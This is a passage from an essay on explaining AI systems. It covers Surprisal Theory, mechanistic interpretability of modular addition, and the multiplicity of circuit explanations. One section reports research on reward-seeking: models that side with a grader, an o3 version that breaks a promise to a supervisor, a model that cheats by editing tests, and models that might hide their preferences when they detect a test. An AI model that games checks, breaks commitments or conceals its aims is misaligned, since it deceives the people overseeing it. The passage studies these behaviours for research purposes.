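This gives Surprisal Theory a functional account. The reader's task is to work out the structure of a sentence as it arrives, and the effort depends on how much each word changes the reader's beliefs. On this view, a language model is only an instrument for estimating p(w), and its internal workings don't matter. But its probabilities have to match what readers expect, and a model trained on far more text than any person has read may be the wrong instrument.

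Surprisal Theory also makes predictions that can fail. If reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability, a drop from 0.5 to 0.05 should slow readers as much as a drop from 0.01 to 0.001, because both are tenfold. If it depends on the probability itself, the first drop should have 50 times the effect. Researchers have reported evidence for both versions. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues cite a large 2024 study that found no evidence that surprisal explains why some sentences are so hard to parse.

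Buxó-Lugo and colleagues are therefore right about the probabilities, which on their own amount at most to a bare computational theory. But their argument is weaker against Surprisal Theory itself, because researchers could answer most of their criticism by choosing a language model before looking at the reading times and explaining why its predictions should resemble a reader's.

### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

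The work on ciphers and reading treats the training objective as a source of habits or probabilities. That work doesn't show what a model is trying to achieve, which matters more after reinforcement learning. A grader's scores usually reward what developers want, and when they do, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to do what developers intend. More observations of these cases won't distinguish the two models, just as recording when the two deer flee wouldn't distinguish the deer.

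The obvious way to test whether a model aims to do its task or to earn reward is to make the two conflict. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe a model that had to produce a random odd number and answered 4 when a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. But models often suspect that such a conflict is a test. In another case, a model's choice looked like loyalty to users, although it had reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

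Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed through training instead of through the prompt:

1. They generated thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world where the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
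3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They measured how much the copies' behavior differed.

If G is the grader, D the other party, f a behavior and ¬f its opposite, the measure is

rate of f when (G wants f, D wants ¬f) − rate of f when (G wants ¬f, D wants f).

A positive result means that the model's output tends to agree with the grader over the other party. If neither party influences the output, the result should be about zero, whatever the model's default tendencies are.

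The documents need to describe the second party as well as the grader. If they described only the grader's taste for a certain style of code, a model that adopted the style might be pleasing the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

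They applied the method to o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, using versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The last two columns show how often an early and a late version broke the promise:

| What the documents taught | If the model follows the grader | If it follows the leadership | Early version | Late version |
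|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | Breaks the promise | Keeps it | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | Keeps the promise | Breaks it | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

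The experiments also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The model's tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law increased during training. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. This is an important control, because if the model had only become better at absorbing documents, the gaps should have grown for every pair.

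*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests its method on models with known loyalties. The researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although on three of the four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

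This is a much more direct test of a claim about purpose than the experiments on ciphers, because the rival hypotheses predict opposite changes. It avoids some of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about inferring goals from behavior, since the experimenters changed the model's beliefs instead of only watching it. But it still requires assuming that the documents changed those beliefs without also changing the model's goals or how it makes decisions. To make this more likely, the experimenters used documents that described what each party wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it. The documents still had some side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

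The method also can't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being retrained. A model with either motive would change its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed. Documents saying that the grader's scores no longer affect the model might distinguish the two motives, because only a model that valued approval for its own sake would still have a reason to seek it.

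A result near zero is harder to interpret than a large gap. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results were reliable, and models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents. If a new model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to the grader, or the documents might not have worked. More capable models might also recognize the documents as part of a test and hide their preferences. Researchers could rule out some of these possibilities by first using the same documents on a copy of the new model trained to please the grader. If that copy showed a large gap and the original didn't, this would be strong evidence against the claim that the original seeks reward, at least for the kinds of task tested.

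## Explaining the internal workings of trained networks

Højmark and colleagues studied models from the outside, but researchers can also look inside. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what work would remain if scientists could record everything in a brain and change its activity at will. Researchers already have close to this level of access to artificial networks. Anyone who has the files of a trained network can read the strength of every connection, record every unit's activity and set any unit to any value. Researchers may still need functional accounts even with this access, because Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to a microprocessor and their methods still didn't reveal how it worked.

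Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks by finding the algorithms they run and the parts that run them. Several have sorted their methods by Marr's levels. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model that completes sentences grammatically. The claim that it can do this is at the computational level. A claim at the algorithmic level might be that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and chooses a verb to match. A claim at the implementation level might be that certain neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural. He and colleagues think that most research has concentrated on implementation, with some on algorithms, and that the computational level remains relatively unexplored. Their own example at that level describes the mapping from inputs to outputs but not why the model computes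 it, which Marr also included in that level.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide Marr's middle level into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies what it does with those representations. They point out that full access to a network's internals doesn't provide either interpretation. One can call a network's lists of numbers its representations and its whole sequence of calculations its algorithm, but these labels fit every network and explain nothing.

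### Addition on a circle

Researchers know what a network computes if they trained it on one simple mapping. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They trained their main network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorized those pairs and failed on the others, and it learned to add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

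A clock face performs addition modulo 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network did something similar. For a modulus p and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The procedure is:

1. Turn a into a position on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b.
2. Find the position of the sum with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
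3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Repeat this for several values of k, called frequencies, and add up the scores.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With k = 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9, or 102.9 degrees after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The scores are:

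| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads by only 0.38, so a small error could change the result. With two, it leads by 1.6. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

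Experiments can test each step of this account. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's prediction error, whereas removing all the others reduced it by 70 percent. If the network had still relied on memorized answers, removing a few frequencies should have done little harm. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When they replaced the activity of those units with the formula, the error rose by only 3 percent.

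### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and reported that very similar networks used a different one. The Clock has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs. A network can do this with attention, which varies the weight given to each input. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that both inputs always had equal weight. According to their analysis, these networks found the midpoint between the two positions instead of adding the angles. They called this the Pizza, because the midpoints lie inside the circle and each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

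In the Pizza, the score of an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. With k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but 0.22 for 6 and 3, so the correct answer's lead falls from 0.34 to 0.08. On a twelve-hour clock face, the method fails completely for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the center of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

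The two procedures can therefore give identical answers but different scores. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the distance between the inputs, and found 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they left the fixed-attention network with only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75 percent. That network got 33 percent of sums right with one circle and 91 percent with three, while the network with ordinary attention got every sum right with only three. In further experiments, the apparent procedure changed sharply as the strength of attention increased, at a point that depended on the network's width.

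The researchers could run these tests because they knew the task, so they could identify the correct answer's score and derive what each procedure implied. But they couldn't tell from the task which procedure to expect. The task also didn't determine the frequencies, which depend on the random numbers a network starts with, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

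McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed the contrast between the Clock and the Pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one abstract algorithm, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A trained network narrows down the answer less exactly. In the table above, k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and k = 2 gives positive scores to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 scores positively on both. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fitted this well.

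In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that the two kinds of network are nearly the same even in their details. They examined hundreds of newly trained networks and two that Zhong's group had published. In the first layer after attention, the supposed Clock network had the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Networks that received the two numbers side by side did look different, because they kept the numbers' positions separate instead of adding them first.

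Outputs alone may be a poor guide to this dispute. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used artificial scores generated from the Pizza formula and found that Clock terms still explained 81 percent of their variation. A better test is whether adding Pizza terms improves the fit. Adding them improved it by 19 percentage points for the artificial scores but by at most about a tenth of a point for the trained networks in that study, so those networks' outputs resemble a Clock's. However, the scores of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' side-by-side networks also barely depended on the distance between the inputs, even though their first layer did not add the angles.

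Whether there is one algorithm here or two depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers, which Marr's levels don't specify. Measurements can answer the narrower question of whether a certain layer adds angles or averages positions. The current evidence favors averaging in the networks Zhong and colleagues studied.

Researchers can also be misled when they infer a large language model's procedure from its task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Someone reasoning from the task alone might instead look for a circle with twelve positions, because a question such as which month comes six months after August calls for addition modulo 12.

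### Many explanations for one small network

A language model's training objective applies to its output as a whole and doesn't specify what any group of neurons contributes. A researcher studying such a group therefore has to propose a mapping and an encoding together, as with Shagrir's three-state device, but for thousands of units that can each take a continuous range of values.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit a trained network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or perfectly. They knew the whole network's input-output mapping, but not what its six hidden neurons did.

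They first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activity into a range that stands for 0 and a range that stands for 1. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in all, not counting readings that merely swap 0 and 1.

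Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. For example, one algorithm for exclusive or checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while another checks whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one is. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter records the activity of certain neurons on one input and inserts it while the network processes another. If those neurons hold an intermediate result, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's would if someone swapped the same result. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

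As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

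Many of these explanations had passed only a weak test. The test counts a circuit as perfect if it gives the right answers by itself, even if it doesn't match how the full network would respond to interference. In a simple example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two parts, A and B, each copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Either part alone reproduces the output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

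Suppose that the input is 0 and an experimenter sets B to 1. The output changes to 1, which refutes the explanation that leaves out B. Setting A to 1 refutes the explanation that leaves out A. Only the explanation that includes both parts remains, and the experimenter has ruled out the others without knowing what the device is for.

Interchange interventions didn't remove the ambiguity in the exclusive-or network. They test the neurons that an explanation includes, so they may not reveal that it wrongly omits others. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every omission. They also consider accepting several explanations at once, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. That seems reasonable for explanations that predict the same result for every intervention, but the circuit with only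 A and the circuit with only B don't.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

A network may spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers often translate its activity into new variables before they intervene. Geiger and colleagues set out the general condition for a successful match. If L is the network, H the algorithm, i a change to the network, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of changes, then

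τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Changing the network, running it and translating the result into the algorithm's terms should give the same outcome as translating the change first and then running the algorithm. This requirement rules out the claim that a rock performs addition, but it leaves open which translations to allow.

An example based on one of theirs shows why that matters. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in that both match or neither does. Suppose a device works out whether the first pair matches (d₁), then computes the final answer (d₂) in a single step from all four objects. It never compares the second pair separately. But d₁ and d₂ agree exactly when the second pair matches. A translation that defines a variable as their agreement will therefore yield a comparison of the second pair, and the redescribed device will meet the condition.

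Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unrestricted translations make the condition almost empty for interchange interventions. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network if:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- no layer loses the information that distinguishes one input from another;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
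- the steps of the algorithm can be lined up with the layers of the network; and
- the network performs the task correctly.

Each state of a layer identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated translation can use that input to compute what the algorithm would be doing at that point. After a swap, the translation can select a network state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The translation is then performing the computation attributed to the network.

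Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. On the task of comparing pairs, linear translations, which build each new variable from a weighted sum of neurons, were much worse at finding the algorithm's intermediate results in the third layer than in earlier ones. Flexible translations found the intermediate results of two different algorithms almost perfectly in every layer. They even scored above 80 percent on untrained networks with random connections.

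The results for language models were more extreme. In one task, a sentence mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and says that Kristi gave something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million connection strengths. Only the two largest had learned the task, but flexible translations scored 100 percent on untrained models of every size, so the test was not severe.

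Restricting the translation to linear maps makes the test harder to pass. With the largest model, the scores of linear translations rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This suggests that the translations were detecting something the model had learned, though they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. However, there is evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, so a linear search could miss a real mechanism.

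Another way to restrict translations is to require that they predict new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible translation on names that weren't in its training data, it scored low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned one would work elsewhere. The new cases have to differ from the training examples in a relevant way, since some flexible translations did succeed on new examples of the same kind. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalization and prediction are the best context for deciding which translations to allow.

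If researchers may choose any level of detail and any alignment, Marr's computational and algorithmic levels merge. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that two networks then count as having the same interpretation whenever they compute the same mapping. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network a variable is represented.

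Researchers can therefore refute an explanation by comparing against an untrained network, trying a set of new names or intervening on a neglected neuron, before anyone says what the component is for. This is strong evidence against the claim that such explanations are testable only with a functional account. Full access lets researchers run these tests, but they still have to choose an encoding and limit how freely they revise it.

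### Standards for circuit explanations

Researchers have since looked for the same ambiguity in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior almost equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion connection strengths, but reported that they were interchangeable. If so, they may be different implementations of the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it studied were not interchangeable. In that case, a researcher's choice of method can change what the explanation implies about the model.

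Some of these choices are easy to overlook. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that define a behavior with others that mean the same can produce a substantially different circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting their activity to zero and replacing it with activity from another input, and found that the results disagreed completely for the same neurons. The study also tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

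Several proposals from 2026 aim to make such choices visible. *Position* (2026) audits ten well-known interpretability papers and argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions that allow their experiments to single out one causal explanation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for anyone who claims to have found a minimal circuit:

- The circuit is enough to produce the behavior, and the model needs it.
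- It contains only a small part of the network.
- It works on data that the researchers didn't use to find it.
- Interventions have the predicted effects.
- It does better than a suitable baseline.
- The search finds the same circuit from other random starting points and when ties are broken differently.

A sample explanation of the task with two names met most of these conditions but not the last. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* described the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem and proposed judging explanations by their faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and intelligibility to people.

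Neither list requires an account of function. Researchers have to choose which behavior a circuit is supposed to produce, but that choice specifies only the circuit's causal role.

*Computational Mode*, part of an online guide to the validity of interpretability claims, requires an account of purpose for claims at Marr's computational level. A researcher must specify the mapping, explain why it is the right solution to a real part of predicting language, and show that the model's mistakes occur where the problem itself is unclear. If the reason is missing, the guide downgrades the claim to the algorithmic level rather than declaring it untestable. By this standard, most published work on the task with two names uses computational-level language for claims that are only algorithmic.

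The guide's example of a successful claim is a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes phrases such as "from 1732 to" with a later year. The guide justifies this mapping on the grounds that English text rarely puts the later year first, so a model that ignored the order would predict badly. This justification is sensible but a weak test, because one could give a similar reason for almost any regularity in a model's training text. The analysis of mistakes is a better test. According to the guide, the model's errors clustered at the boundary where the task is ambiguous. Errors scattered among easy cases would have counted against the account, even if the circuit had passed every item on the checklist.

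The missing "why" matters more when researchers study deception, which He and colleagues use as an example. Suppose a model's activity seems to encode the correct answer to a question while the model gives a false one. Researchers can test this by changing the encoded answer and checking the effect on new questions. But the finding could be the same whether the model is misleading a user or writing a liar's lines in a play. He and colleagues place two questions at the computational level: what a false answer achieves and what would count as success. To answer them, researchers could check whether the false answers continue when the model has no play to write, and whether they stop when misleading the user would no longer benefit the model.
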